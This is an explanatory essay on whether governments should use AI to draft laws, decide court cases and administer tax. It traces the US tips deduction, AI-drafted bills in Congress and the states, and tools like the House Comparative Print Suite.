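# Should governments use AI to draft laws, reason about court cases and carry out tax compliance?

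## How law is written, interpreted and applied, and what can be handed to AI

A legislature passes a statute, an executive agency adds detailed regulations, officials apply both to particular people and firms, and courts settle the disputes that follow. Tax offices have used computers for parts of this work since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can read and write legal text is newer, and legislators, regulators, judges and tax officials have all begun to use it since about 2023. Whether they should depends a good deal on the task, because software that is fine for finding an old statute may be a poor choice for ruling on somebody's tax bill.

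### One rule, from campaign promise to courtroom

A recent American tax rule went through most of these stages in under two years. While running for president in 2024, Donald Trump promised to end income tax on tips. The promise left most details open, including who counts as a tipped worker, what counts as a tip and how much anyone may deduct. Someone had to settle each point in words that a tax office could apply and a court could interpret.

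In Congress that job usually falls to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn a legislator's policy idea into precise bill text. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, an attorney there must first understand the problem, its factual and legal setting, and the policy the member intends. Members need not use the office, but its attorneys work on most House legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* noted that the office had about 50 attorneys at the time and that the law that set it up requires it to be impartial on policy. Counsel are therefore responsible to the member for making the text do what the member asked, while the member is responsible for the policy itself.

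Legislators then vote. Congress passed the tips deduction in July 2025 as one provision of a very large budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Workers may deduct up to $25,000 of tips a year from 2025 to 2028, and the deduction shrinks for people with higher incomes, according to Thomson Reuters' *Final Rule on Tips Deduction Released*. Members of Congress answer for these choices to voters, who can remove them.

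Congress deliberately left the Treasury Secretary to list the occupations that qualify, which must have "customarily and regularly" received tips by the end of 2024. Agencies fill gaps like this through rulemaking, the procedure by which an executive agency makes binding regulations under a statute. In the United States the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final text. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, proposed their list in September 2025. They held a public hearing that October and received over 300 comments, according to the IRS (2026). The final regulations name more than 70 occupations. They also define a tip as a payment the customer makes voluntarily, in an amount the customer decides and does not negotiate, according to a summary by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older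 people. The officials who wrote the regulations are unelected, but they answer to a Secretary whom the president can dismiss, to Congress, which can change the statute, and to the courts, which can strike a regulation down.

The IRS then has to apply the rule to millions of people. A worker checks the list, enters the tips on Schedule 1-A and files a return. The agency added some occupations late, including floral designers, visual artists and gas pump attendants. Its *Claiming “no tax on tips” deduction for occupations* says that claiming the deduction may now require an amended return. Software handles most returns from start to finish. When the IRS and a taxpayer disagree, the taxpayer can ask the agency to reconsider and then go to court.

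Workers in the cannabis industry cannot claim the deduction, even if their occupation is on the list and their state has legalised cannabis, because the Treasury treats their work as illegal under federal law (Spidell, *Qualified tips deduction final regulation adopted*, 2026). This exclusion is likely to be disputed. A shop worker in California, for example, might claim the deduction anyway, receive a bill and challenge it in the US Tax Court. The judge would have to decide whether the statute permits the exclusion, and the ruling could become a precedent, meaning a decision that later courts must or may follow. Federal judges are not elected, but they are held accountable because they give reasons in public and a higher court can reverse their decisions.

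### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for several quite different technologies, and the differences matter more in law than in most fields.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, and it gives the same output for the same input. It works well for much of the tips deduction. The system takes the year's qualifying tips, ignores anything above $25,000, then subtracts $100 for every $1,000 by which a single person's income exceeds $150,000. A single casino dealer with $30,000 in tips and an income of $160,000 gets $25,000 less $1,000, or $24,000, and anyone can check each step. A rule-based system is harder to use where the law is not a formula. For tips to people who own a stake in the business, the Treasury replaced a blanket prohibition with a facts-and-circumstances test, the National Law Review reported. An official applying such a test weighs the whole situation, and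 no programmer can list in advance every circumstance that might matter.

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that someone writes out. To build one that flags doubtful tax returns, a tax authority gathers old returns and the results of past audits. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its scores match those results as closely as possible, and the finished model scores returns that no auditor has seen. Such models can pick up subtle patterns that older methods miss, which is why fraud detection is the most common use of AI in tax offices, according to *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. However, a score often comes without reasons that an official could give to a taxpayer. Scores also reflect which taxpayers were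 audited in the past. If auditors mostly examined restaurant workers, the model will be good at spotting restaurant workers' mistakes and may miss everyone else's.

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a machine-learning model that produces text in answer to a prompt. It is trained on text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as "predicting what is a sensible next word". He takes it as a sign that LLMs cannot supply the policy judgment that good legislation needs. That conclusion may be too quick, since a system can do difficult work by predicting text.

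A legal citation has a regular form: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. An LLM trained on many citations can produce a new one that looks right in every part. If the real case appeared often enough in the training text, the most likely continuation is the real citation. Otherwise, the most likely continuation may still look like a citation, and prediction alone does not check whether the case exists. An invented citation is an example of a hallucination, which is fluent model output that is false or made up.

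Chatbots also invent statutes. John McCullough, who heads the office that reviews every bill in South Dakota's legislature, asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative question, and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot apologised and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) reports his account, along with that of Kent Roe, a state representative who asks the same question ten times and trusts the answer if nine replies are much alike. Repetition catches some inventions, because a made-up citation often changes from one attempt to the next, but a model can also make the same mistake ten times. Many legal research products now search a database of real cases first and have the LLM write from the results, which makes invented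 cases rarer. The LLM can still misdescribe a real case, so somebody has to read the source.

### How much gets handed over

AI use has spread quickly. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* reports surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in which 44% of American state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. The NCSL's Will Clark suspects that the true figure is higher, because some users will not admit it. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and they may not be typical of federal judges. Preliminary data in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world body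 of parliaments, put the share of parliaments using AI at 88%. The OECD found that over 90% of the administrations in its tax forum were using or introducing AI by 2023.

Someone who used AI to look up a statute and someone who had a chatbot write a bill can both answer "yes" in such a survey. Dividing delegation into four levels distinguishes these uses.

| Level | Lawmaking | Courts | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
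| **Assist:** AI finds or explains | A chatbot finds other states' laws on a subject | A judge uses AI search to look for precedents | A virtual assistant answers a taxpayer's question |
| **Draft:** AI writes and a person approves | A legislator asks a chatbot for the first draft of a bill | An LLM writes an order, which a judge edits and signs | An LLM writes a letter, which an official checks and sends |
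| **Recommend:** AI proposes an outcome | Software picks out regulations to repeal, and officials choose among them | A risk score suggests whether to release a defendant before trial | A model ranks returns for audit, and an official opens the cases |
| **Decide:** AI's output takes effect by itself | Software would amend a regulation without anyone's approval | Software would rule on a small claim without a judge | Software calculates a refund and pays it |

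Most recorded uses of AI in legislatures and courts are at the assist and draft levels. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator and lawyer, had two days to find out which states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and a colleague used her research to amend his bill, according to Hult. Another South Dakota legislator, Scott Odenbach, has asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills. Judges told the Northwestern researchers that they use AI mainly for legal research (30%) and for reviewing documents (15.5%). Drafting with AI has already caused embarrassment. The Washington Post (2026) reported that a congressional staffer pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of the defence bill. Federal judges have also withdrawn orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Recommendation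 is further along in the executive branch. Virginia's governor ordered state agencies in July 2025 to use a company's AI to scan their regulations for possible cuts, according to McQue.

Tax administration reached the "decide" level long before LLMs existed. Few people object when software adds up a return and sends out the refund, because the rules are public, the arithmetic is easy to check, and a taxpayer who spots an error can point to the line. The kind of software matters as well as the level of delegation, so a rule-based system that decides may be less worrying than an LLM that drafts.

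The levels also overlap in practice. An official who approves every recommendation has in effect let the software decide, and a draft can settle policy before anyone has discussed it. The words "customarily and regularly" in the tips statute stop a lawyer from relabelling part of a fee as a tip. A first draft without them would have been a different policy, and a busy legislator might not have noticed. This is why I doubt that drafting is clerical work a legislature can hand over freely. Unlike legislative counsel, who begin with the problem, a chatbot begins with whatever the prompt contains.

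### Two tests

Two tests apply to every use of AI in the following chapters. The first is performance, meaning whether the work gets better, faster or cheaper. The second is legitimacy, meaning whether the people bound by the law can still accept that it was made and applied by those entitled to do so.

Performance concerns the result, and researchers can often measure it by counting errors, hours or money. Legitimacy concerns how the result came about, including who had the authority to decide, whether they considered objections, and whether anyone can demand reasons from them or remove them from office. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an LLM had produced the list of tipped occupations in an afternoon, and it matched the Treasury's list word for word. The LLM would have performed much better, since the officials needed months. But Congress gave the task to the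 Secretary, and over 300 people and groups had written in to argue about it. If the LLM's list had simply taken effect, a worker whose job was missing could not have found anyone who had weighed the case for including it.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has written this distinction into its rules. Every institutional document must carry a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement. A fully automated document has no institutional standing, and nobody may cite it as an official source even if its content is sound (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). Conversely, a legislature can debate a bill properly, vote on it in public and still enact a confused law.

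AI drafting does not seem illegitimate in itself, since elected members have never written most of their own laws. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that "a lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns", and legislators have long borrowed text from other states and from interest groups. If a bill drafted by an intern is legitimate because members adopted it, the same should go for a bill drafted by an LLM. But on this argument, legitimacy depends entirely on the adoption. A member can ask an intern why a clause is there and expect an honest account of where it came from. An LLM will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more predicted text and may have little to do with how the clause arose. The member then has to understand the clause well enough to defend it unaided.

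Parliaments have hardly begun to work out who should do that defending. In its survey of 118 parliamentary chambers in 89 countries, published in November 2026, the IPU acknowledges that accountability for AI "remains largely unaddressed". Rey (2026) highlights this passage in *Governance, Data, Technology* and adds that the IPU mostly assigns responsibility for AI to staff and does not ask whether elected members should answer for it.

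People also disagree about whether good performance could ever make up for a lack of human authority. At the NCSL's 2026 summit, Mark Egge, who calls himself an AI evangelist, argued that blanket requirements for human review are becoming outdated and that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. Rey takes him to mean that fewer decisions would need a person each year as AI systems build up a track record. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernise, would permanently reserve voting, signing and authenticating the official record for people. If legislators vote because citizens chose them to, even a perfect record of performance is no reason to let software vote in their place.

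## Writing bills with language models

Legislators began introducing AI-written text within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that supported Congress paying attention to AI. McQue reports that he called it the first federal legislation by an AI. California's legislature adopted an AI-drafted resolution that August, according to Palo Alto Online's *AI drafts resolution for state Legislature on use of artificial intelligence use* (2023). Resolutions like these only express an opinion, but in the same year the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) describes it as the first known AI-written law.

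Unlike Lieu, who wanted people to know about the chatbot, many users now keep quiet about drafting with AI. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that congressional staffers told Politico in August 2026 that AI drafting was becoming routine in the House of Representatives, though one said it still feels taboo.

### From a prompt to an introduced bill

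Suppose a member of Congress visits a school with a broken boiler and decides that the federal government should help replace old school heating systems. A staffer with no legal training has to draft the bill. She asks a chatbot for one that gives states $510 million a year for this purpose.

A minute later she has six pages that look like a bill, with a short title, findings, definitions, an instruction to the Secretary of Education to make grants, a formula for dividing the money and a deadline for a report to Congress. Her prompt specified only the purpose, the amount and the recipients. The draft also specifies how old a heating system has to be, whether states must add their own money, what happens to money they don't spend, and whether the Secretary "shall" or "may" make the grants. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* uses those two words to show how much small differences matter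 in legislation. A state that meets the conditions can insist on its grant if the bill says "shall", but the Secretary can refuse if it says "may".

The staffer reads the draft, asks for a few changes and shows it to a senior colleague. She then sends it to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, where an attorney who knows education law would normally question her about the member's aims and rewrite the text. Most drafts are never introduced. In the April 2025 *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the head of the office reported that it had prepared 30,494 bills during the previous two-year Congress, while members introduced 10,564.

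She could also skip the legal review. By the time of that testimony, the office had opened a "formatting only" track, in which it puts a client's text into the proper form without reviewing its legal substance. Burke's reason was sensible, since some clients do not want a full review and the attorneys are short of time. But an AI draft already looks finished, and the people least able to spot its faults may be the most likely to decide that it needs only formatting.

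Once the member introduces the bill, a committee can amend it and both chambers have to pass it, so an error must get past many people to become law. But Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House, told McQue that policy staff there worry a lobbyist could hand AI-written language straight to a committee chair, and the legislature might pass it without any lawyer having read it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

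### Where the drafts go wrong

Wade Ballou, who ran the House office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI misses nuances such as the differences among a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A staffer who asks for a bill giving volunteer firefighters $1,000 in federal support could get any of the four, which are worth very different amounts.

| Legal instrument | How it works | Worth to a volunteer taxed at 22% | Worth to a volunteer who owes no income tax |
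|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Subtracts $1,000 from taxable income | $220 | $0 |
| Exclusion | Leaves a $1,000 payment from the fire department out of income | $220 | $0 |
| Credit | Subtracts up to $1,000 from the tax itself | $1,000 | $0, or $1,000 if the credit is refundable |
| Grant | An agency pays a tax-free $1,000 to people who apply | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A deduction meant to help poorer volunteers would do nothing for the poorest of them. People make this mistake too. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* points out that such distinctions confused congressional staff long before chatbots existed.

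Faulty definitions are harder to spot because they can be written in good English. A person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines a state as only the 50 states. If the school heating draft said "The term 'State' means each of the 50 States", the staffer would miss the mistake, because she knows that there are 50 states.

The formula divides the $510 million equally among the States, so each gets $10.2 million. Washington DC also has old school boilers, and its residents pay federal taxes, but its application has to fail because DC is not a "State" under the definition and the bill gives the Secretary no authority to pay anyone else. A tribal nation that applies for the schools it runs will be turned down for the same reason. Nobody in the member's office decided to leave out the children in these schools, and the member may even have promised the money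 to a tribal school back home.

Adding "and the District of Columbia" to the definition solves part of the problem and reduces each share to $10 million. Tribal nations are harder to add. If the drafter counts every federally recognised tribe as a State, more than 570 tribes each get as much as California, and everyone's share drops below $1 million. Each tribe also takes on every duty that the bill places on states, such as surveying all the boilers in its territory. A drafter would more likely set aside part of the money for tribes. If that were 2%, or $10.2 million, DC and the 50 states would get $9.8 million each. Whether 2% is fair, how to divide it, and whether Puerto Rico and the other territories should get anything are policy questions, which counsel would put to the member before writing the clause. A current LLM would very probably name DC and the tribes, but only if the staffer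 thought to ask whom her definition left out.

The repaired bill also needs a definition of "Indian Tribe", which drafters often borrow from the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act. For decades that definition was in section 450b of title 25 of the US Code. The Code's editors moved it to section 5304 in 2016, so a model trained on many older statutes may well produce the old number. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, told Politico that incorrect references are "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". A wrong number does more damage in a bill that amends existing law, because such bills consist largely of short instructions, such as to strike one date from a numbered paragraph and insert another. If the paragraph number is wrong, the instruction changes some other rule or has no effect.

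Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, and software can check a citation against the Code. But even an excellent model has to make policy choices for the member wherever the prompt leaves them out. The House once had a way of avoiding this. According to TaxProf Blog, Ward Hussey, its main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, started from the members' broad decisions, questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives, and only then wrote the text. In the mid-1990s the tax-writing committee began to require legislative language before its markup, the session at which members discuss and amend a bill. This meant the text could be written before the policy was settled, and a chatbot can now produce it before anyone has discussed the policy.

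The same article suggests that AI could help restore some of the lost expertise if people used it repeatedly, in dialogue with experts. For instance, the staffer could ask the LLM for the twenty questions a drafter would ask her, take them to the member, and send the answers to the attorneys. The answers would probably help them more than six pages of finished-looking text.

### The strain on legislative counsel

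For its report of 17 August 2026, Politico interviewed eight officials who deal or have dealt with the House office. One person who has advised the office on the technology said its attorneys spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

Burke's testimony of April 2025 showed a 72% rise in requests to the office, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the same days of the new one. His testimony of March 2026, which The Next Web reports, covered the first 13 months and showed a rise of only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. In the rest of the 13 months, after the first 60 days, the office received 17,616 requests, about 6% fewer than the 18,708 it had received two years before. Congressional offices seem mainly to have sent their requests earlier. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills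 in Congress* gave the 72% as the rise for 2025 without mentioning the 60 days, which greatly overstates the increase.

Burke did not attribute the 72% to AI either. Demand had been growing for years before ChatGPT could have made much difference. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–2022 Congress.

However, the number of requests is a poor measure of how AI affects the office, because the complaint is about the time each one takes. If one request in five arrived as AI text and needed twice the usual work, the workload would rise by a fifth with no extra requests. Those numbers are invented, and real ones would settle much of the argument. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. He added that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether a human or a computer produced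 it. On his account, bad outside drafts are an old problem that AI makes worse, because they now take almost no effort to produce.

The office has hired many new attorneys and had 78 in 2025, but 58% of them had served for less than ten years. The experts who review the hardest drafts also train the newcomers. Burke warned in 2025 that excessive workload was already leaving attorneys less time to draft alongside congressional staff and teach them to understand legislation. If attorneys spend more of that time repairing AI drafts, staffers will learn less about drafting and have more reason to use a chatbot.

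Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's existing tools, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the attorneys cannot use commercially available AI. A group of the office's staff is now evaluating Microsoft's Copilot, mostly for tasks such as legal research. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026) reports that a House drafting study also proposed two remedies that don't need AI, a portal where offices can track their requests and a simple editor for the non-legal parts of a draft. Staffers may be less tempted to write a bill with a chatbot if they can see when the office will have it ready.

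Nobody knows how much AI-written text becomes law. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. That is somewhat reassuring, but bills could still be partly AI-written, and a single AI-written definition would be enough to exclude DC. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and all bills since 2023 through software that detects AI writing. The software classified 26% of the tributes and other remarks that members submit in writing as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches. Decker found no change in the ideology of substantive bills and no increase in how much members produced. He calls this a first pass, and he withdrew a separate finding about staff after discovering an error. The software would probably also miss an AI draft that counsel had rewritten, and counting bills doesn't measure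 their quality.

### What Congress allows

The chatbot reply in the record of the defence bill came from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. In June 2026 one of her staffers pasted it into the public summary of an amendment, where the first line included the words "Claude responded:". Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use AI. Gizmodo reports that she deleted a post that seemed to confirm the chatbot had at least edited the legislation, and wrote instead that it had only produced the summary. A summary has no legal force, so little harm was done. But apparently nobody read even its first line before filing, and a wrong definition in a bill would be far harder to notice.

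Luna's office had not broken any House rules, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Both chambers let members and staff use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes or let AI make personnel decisions. It also forbids them to let AI finalise legislation, so AI may help write a bill but a person must finalise it.

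Staffers who break the rules can in theory lose access to the tools, lose their jobs or go to prison. No one The Washington Post asked could name a case of formal discipline, and most staffers said they did not know the rules. The House and Senate leave most of the details to individual offices. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has written a stricter policy for her office. Her staff must take AI training, may not use AI to generate final products and face unannounced checks.

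Even a well-enforced ban on AI finalising legislation would not prevent most of the problems. A staffer who corrected a comma in the school heating bill and submitted it would have finalised it, as the ban requires, but the bill would still exclude DC. The rule would be more effective if it required a person to confirm the choices in a draft, including whom it covers and which legal instrument it uses.

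### What small legislatures gain

AI drafting looks more attractive in state legislatures, where members may have no staff. About 60 people help South Dakota's lawmakers with research and drafting, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). State Representative Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who legislates for up to 40 days a year, asks Grok to give his draft bills a "constitutional stress test". In Kansas, Representative Nick Hoheisel told The Economist that he has a heavy workload and no staff, and that research which used to take him hours now takes minutes.

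Access to drafting skill has always been unequal. A trade association can pay a law firm to write a polished bill, while a part-time legislator has to wait for one of the few lawyers the legislature employs. Roe used Grok to help a colleague, John Hughes, fit a proposal for a new class of taxable property into South Dakota's existing tax system. Hult reports that Hughes, a lawyer but not a property tax specialist, told the committee he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning. The episode shows that AI can make a legislator feel better prepared, but it is weak evidence of whether the drafting was sound.

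Priestley's experience in Vermont is better evidence. While using LLMs to see how other states protect the data they hold, she found a Californian law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill modelled on that law. She also uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during hearings, and told The Economist that she has caught some lobbyists lying. In both cases she could verify what the AI found, and she made the decisions.

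Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who serves with Hoheisel in the Kansas House, prefers to read testimony herself. She told KMUW (2026) that legislative staff exist to do some of the work that members now give to AI. That is a fair point about summaries and quick facts, but the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days that February, and several members cited the pace as a reason for using AI. More staff would help, though few legislatures seem likely to hire enough.

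The benefits of AI drafting therefore depend on who checks the drafts. John McCullough's office in South Dakota reviews every proposal before it becomes a bill, whoever wrote it, and he doubts that any AI tool can reliably find conflicts between a bill and existing law. With this safeguard, a bad AI draft mostly wastes time. But the legislatures that gain most from AI also have the fewest reviewers, and a large increase in drafts could overwhelm those reviewers.

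### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Any law made in violation of the amendment would be void. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and Krell does not propose an outright ban on using it for drafting. She planned to introduce the amendment, which would become part of Article IV on the legislature's powers, on 7 December 2026. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it, and then the voters.

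Ryan Calo, the law professor who compared AI with young interns, raises the serious objection that a rule like this has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. Suppose a member decides the main policy in a one-page memo and has an LLM turn it into a 40-page bill. Legislative counsel corrects a dozen clauses, and the chamber passes the bill although most members have read only a summary. A human made the main decision, but nobody made the smaller ones in the clauses that counsel didn't change, so AI may have replaced human decision-making there. Krell did not explain who would determine this or how.

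The penalty makes the vagueness worse, because a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to demand the chat histories of the legislators who wrote the law and try to get it struck down. An office that kept careful records of its AI use would put its laws at greater risk than one that deleted everything. And if a court did void a law on tenants' rights, tenants would lose its protections because of the legislature's mistake. A duty that applies before the vote, such as South Dakota's compulsory legal review, would catch more errors without punishing people who had relied on the law.

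### Authorship or the vote

Krell's proposal assumes that whether a law should bind people depends partly on who makes the choices in it. Hoheisel, who uses chatbots himself, described a similar worry to The Economist: "Your constituents aren't electing Claude or ChatGPT. They're electing you."

But voters do not elect the staff and lobbyists who have long written bills either. If an industry lawyer and an LLM wrote identical bills, and both passed by the same margin after the same debate, it is hard to see why only the lawyer's should be valid. The legislators' vote gives a law its authority, because they can lose their seats. Cary Coglianese, the law professor who doubts that LLMs can supply policy judgment, told NPR that AI could reduce human mistakes and prejudices in lawmaking.

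Who drafts a bill still matters, because it affects how well members can judge the bill before they vote. They know roughly what an industry lawyer wants and can read the draft with suspicion. A chatbot has no client whose interests they could allow for, although the company that sells it may have strong views on a bill about AI. Priestley told McQue that she wonders whether LLMs will be candid about AI's dangers, and was surprised when one was. Calo adds that models trained on existing laws may pull new ones towards past practice. A bad intern's mistakes affect a few bills, but a popular model that tends to define "State" too narrowly could put that error into hundreds of drafts in a single legislative session.

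Coglianese also fears that legislators who rely too much on AI will stop thinking problems through, and Calo that they may never learn to write laws. Calo's concern seems the smaller one, because most members never drafted their own bills. Coglianese's is more serious, because a legislator who does not know what choices a bill contains cannot weigh them, whether a person or an AI made them. A legislature could deal with much of this, without having to detect AI use, by requiring the sponsor of every bill to explain to the committee, on the record, whom the bill covers, whom it leaves out and why it uses the legal instrument it does. Under such a rule, the sponsor of the school heating bill would have had to find out about Washington DC before the vote.

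## Bills that legislators do not read, and whether AI can read them

Legislators often vote on bills they have not read. On 22 May 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that created the tips deduction. It passed the House by a single vote. In early June she wrote that she had not known about a section on pages 278 and 279 that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and that she would have voted no if she had. The Daily Beast's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Scrambles to Explain Voting for Trump's Bill* reports her explanation that members got the full text of the 1,038-page bill very close to the vote and that she had not seen those two pages. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she told a House hearing, according to MeriTalk.

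The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the section, so her mistake did no lasting harm. Other legislators probably made the same mistake but did not admit it.

### Why the text goes unread

Length is the obvious reason legislators do not read bills. Reading 1,038 pages at a minute a page takes more than 17 hours, and few people can follow tax law at that speed. The text also tends to arrive late, because party leaders keep changing it until they have enough votes. The Congressional Data Coalition points out that the Senate sometimes votes on bills that the public cannot yet see. A bill can also change subject before it passes. *Comparative Print Project* (2021), a report by the Clerk of the House, who keeps the chamber's records, cites a bill that began as the United States–Mexico Economic Partnership Act and ended as the Consolidated Appropriations Act, a huge spending law.

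Late release only partly explains Greene's case. The committee responsible for the AI section had published it about ten days before the vote, and journalists had written about it. A search for "artificial intelligence" would have found it, but a member has no reason to run that search on a tax bill unless somebody has warned her.

To get such warnings, members rely on colleagues on the committee that handled the bill, party leaders and their own staff. A member who knows farming can sensibly read the farm bill and trust a colleague about the banking bill. This works well enough for most bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* found that 66% of the measures that reached the House floor in 2019 and 2020 went through a fast procedure with limited debate and no floor amendments. Bills need a two-thirds majority to pass this way, so leaders generally keep the procedure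 for bills that few people oppose.

The arrangement depends on the colleague objecting to the same things as the member. In May 2025 Republican leaders needed almost every Republican vote, so they had little reason to point out a clause that might lead Greene to vote against the bill.

### What one line can hide

Even short federal bills are hard to read, because many of them consist of edits to other laws. This invented amendment would change the tips deduction:

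> Section 224(b)(2)(A) of the Internal Revenue Code of 1986 is amended by striking "$100" and inserting "$200".

The word "tips" appears nowhere in it. A reader has to look up section 224, see that it contains the tips deduction, find that $100 is how much the deduction shrinks for every $1,000 of a single person's income above $150,000, and then calculate the effect. The casino dealer in the earlier example, whose income is $160,000, could deduct $23,000 instead of $24,000. Someone with the same tips and an income of $300,000 could deduct nothing instead of $10,000.

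One line like this takes a few minutes to work out. But in October 2020 the Clerk of the House described a 14-page bill with 48 such provisions, amending four titles of the US Code and a separate act. An instruction can also delete text without quoting it. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, said in 2019 that one line reading "strike this" could remove 100 pages of current law without members knowing what was in them, according to Roll Call's *Confused by Congress' bills?*.

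### Reading requirements and waiting periods

Some reformers want to make members read bills. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has proposed that the Senate wait one day for every 20 pages before voting on a bill, which would have meant 52 days for the 1,038 pages Greene received. Other proposals would require members to swear, before voting for a bill, that they have read it or heard it read.

Congress has not adopted these ideas, probably because nobody can check whether a member who turned the pages took anything in, and because a long delay gives opponents time to organise, which the leaders who control the schedule do not want. Reading aloud has failed where it exists. Any senator can insist that clerks read out a bill, and in June 2025 Democrats made them read the Senate's 940-page version of the budget bill, which took almost 16 hours in a mostly empty chamber.

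Waiting periods have worked somewhat better. House rules require the text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, but a majority can waive the rule and often does for urgent bills. In May 2025, House leaders released their last changes to a bill the evening before the vote. California's voters put a 72-hour wait into the state constitution in 2016, with an exception for emergencies that the governor declares, so legislators there cannot waive it on their own.

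Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, think that giving each legislator more time to read is neither realistic nor necessary. They argue in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published on Schneier on Security, that the problem is that enormous bills have to pass, so members cannot risk rejecting one over a single bad clause. They recommend that legislatures pass narrower bills and leave more time between an amendment and the vote so that the public can examine the amendment.

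Greene's case partly supports them. Other people had read the AI section in time, and a bipartisan group of state legislators signed a letter against it. She needed that information before she voted, and software might have delivered it.

### Software that computes the change

The House already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, for the tedious part of reading a bill. It shows how the bill would change existing law, with deletions crossed out and additions marked, and can also compare two versions of a bill. The tool grew out of a House rule, in force since the end of 2017, that a comparison with existing law must be public before members consider a bill that amends a statute.

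The 2021 bill that made Juneteenth a federal holiday shows how the suite works. The bill added one line to a list of holidays in title 5 of the US Code. The software first identifies the law the bill cites. It then interprets the instruction to insert a line after Memorial Day, retrieves the current list from a database and displays it with the new line in place. The developers analysed 28,014 bills and resolutions and sorted 284,094 phrases from them to teach the software the language of amendments, according to the Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2020).

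The suite gives a warning when it cannot carry out an instruction. The Clerk of the House explained in July 2021 that if someone had run the Juneteenth comparison the day after the Code's editors added the holiday, the software would have reported that it could not make the change properly. Such a warning can mean that the drafter made a mistake, the database is out of date, the software does not support the instruction, or the law has already changed, and a person has to find out which. The warnings make the suite safer than a chatbot, which might invent an answer.

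The program also saves time. A committee lawyer who had spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand saw the program do it in 10 seconds.

It is less clear how often the suite gets a comparison wrong. In 2019 the deputy clerk told a House committee that it was "about 90 percent there", which seems to describe the project's progress rather than its accuracy. The Clerk's report of June 2020 described "a high degree of accuracy" where the database held the relevant law, but gave no percentage. The April 2021 report acknowledged one weakness. A bill on wilderness areas in Colorado had 12 similar paragraphs, and a later version deleted three of them and moved the rest. The software displayed the differences accurately, but a reader could not easily tell which three paragraphs had been deleted. Looser matching would have solved this at the risk of false matches in other bills.

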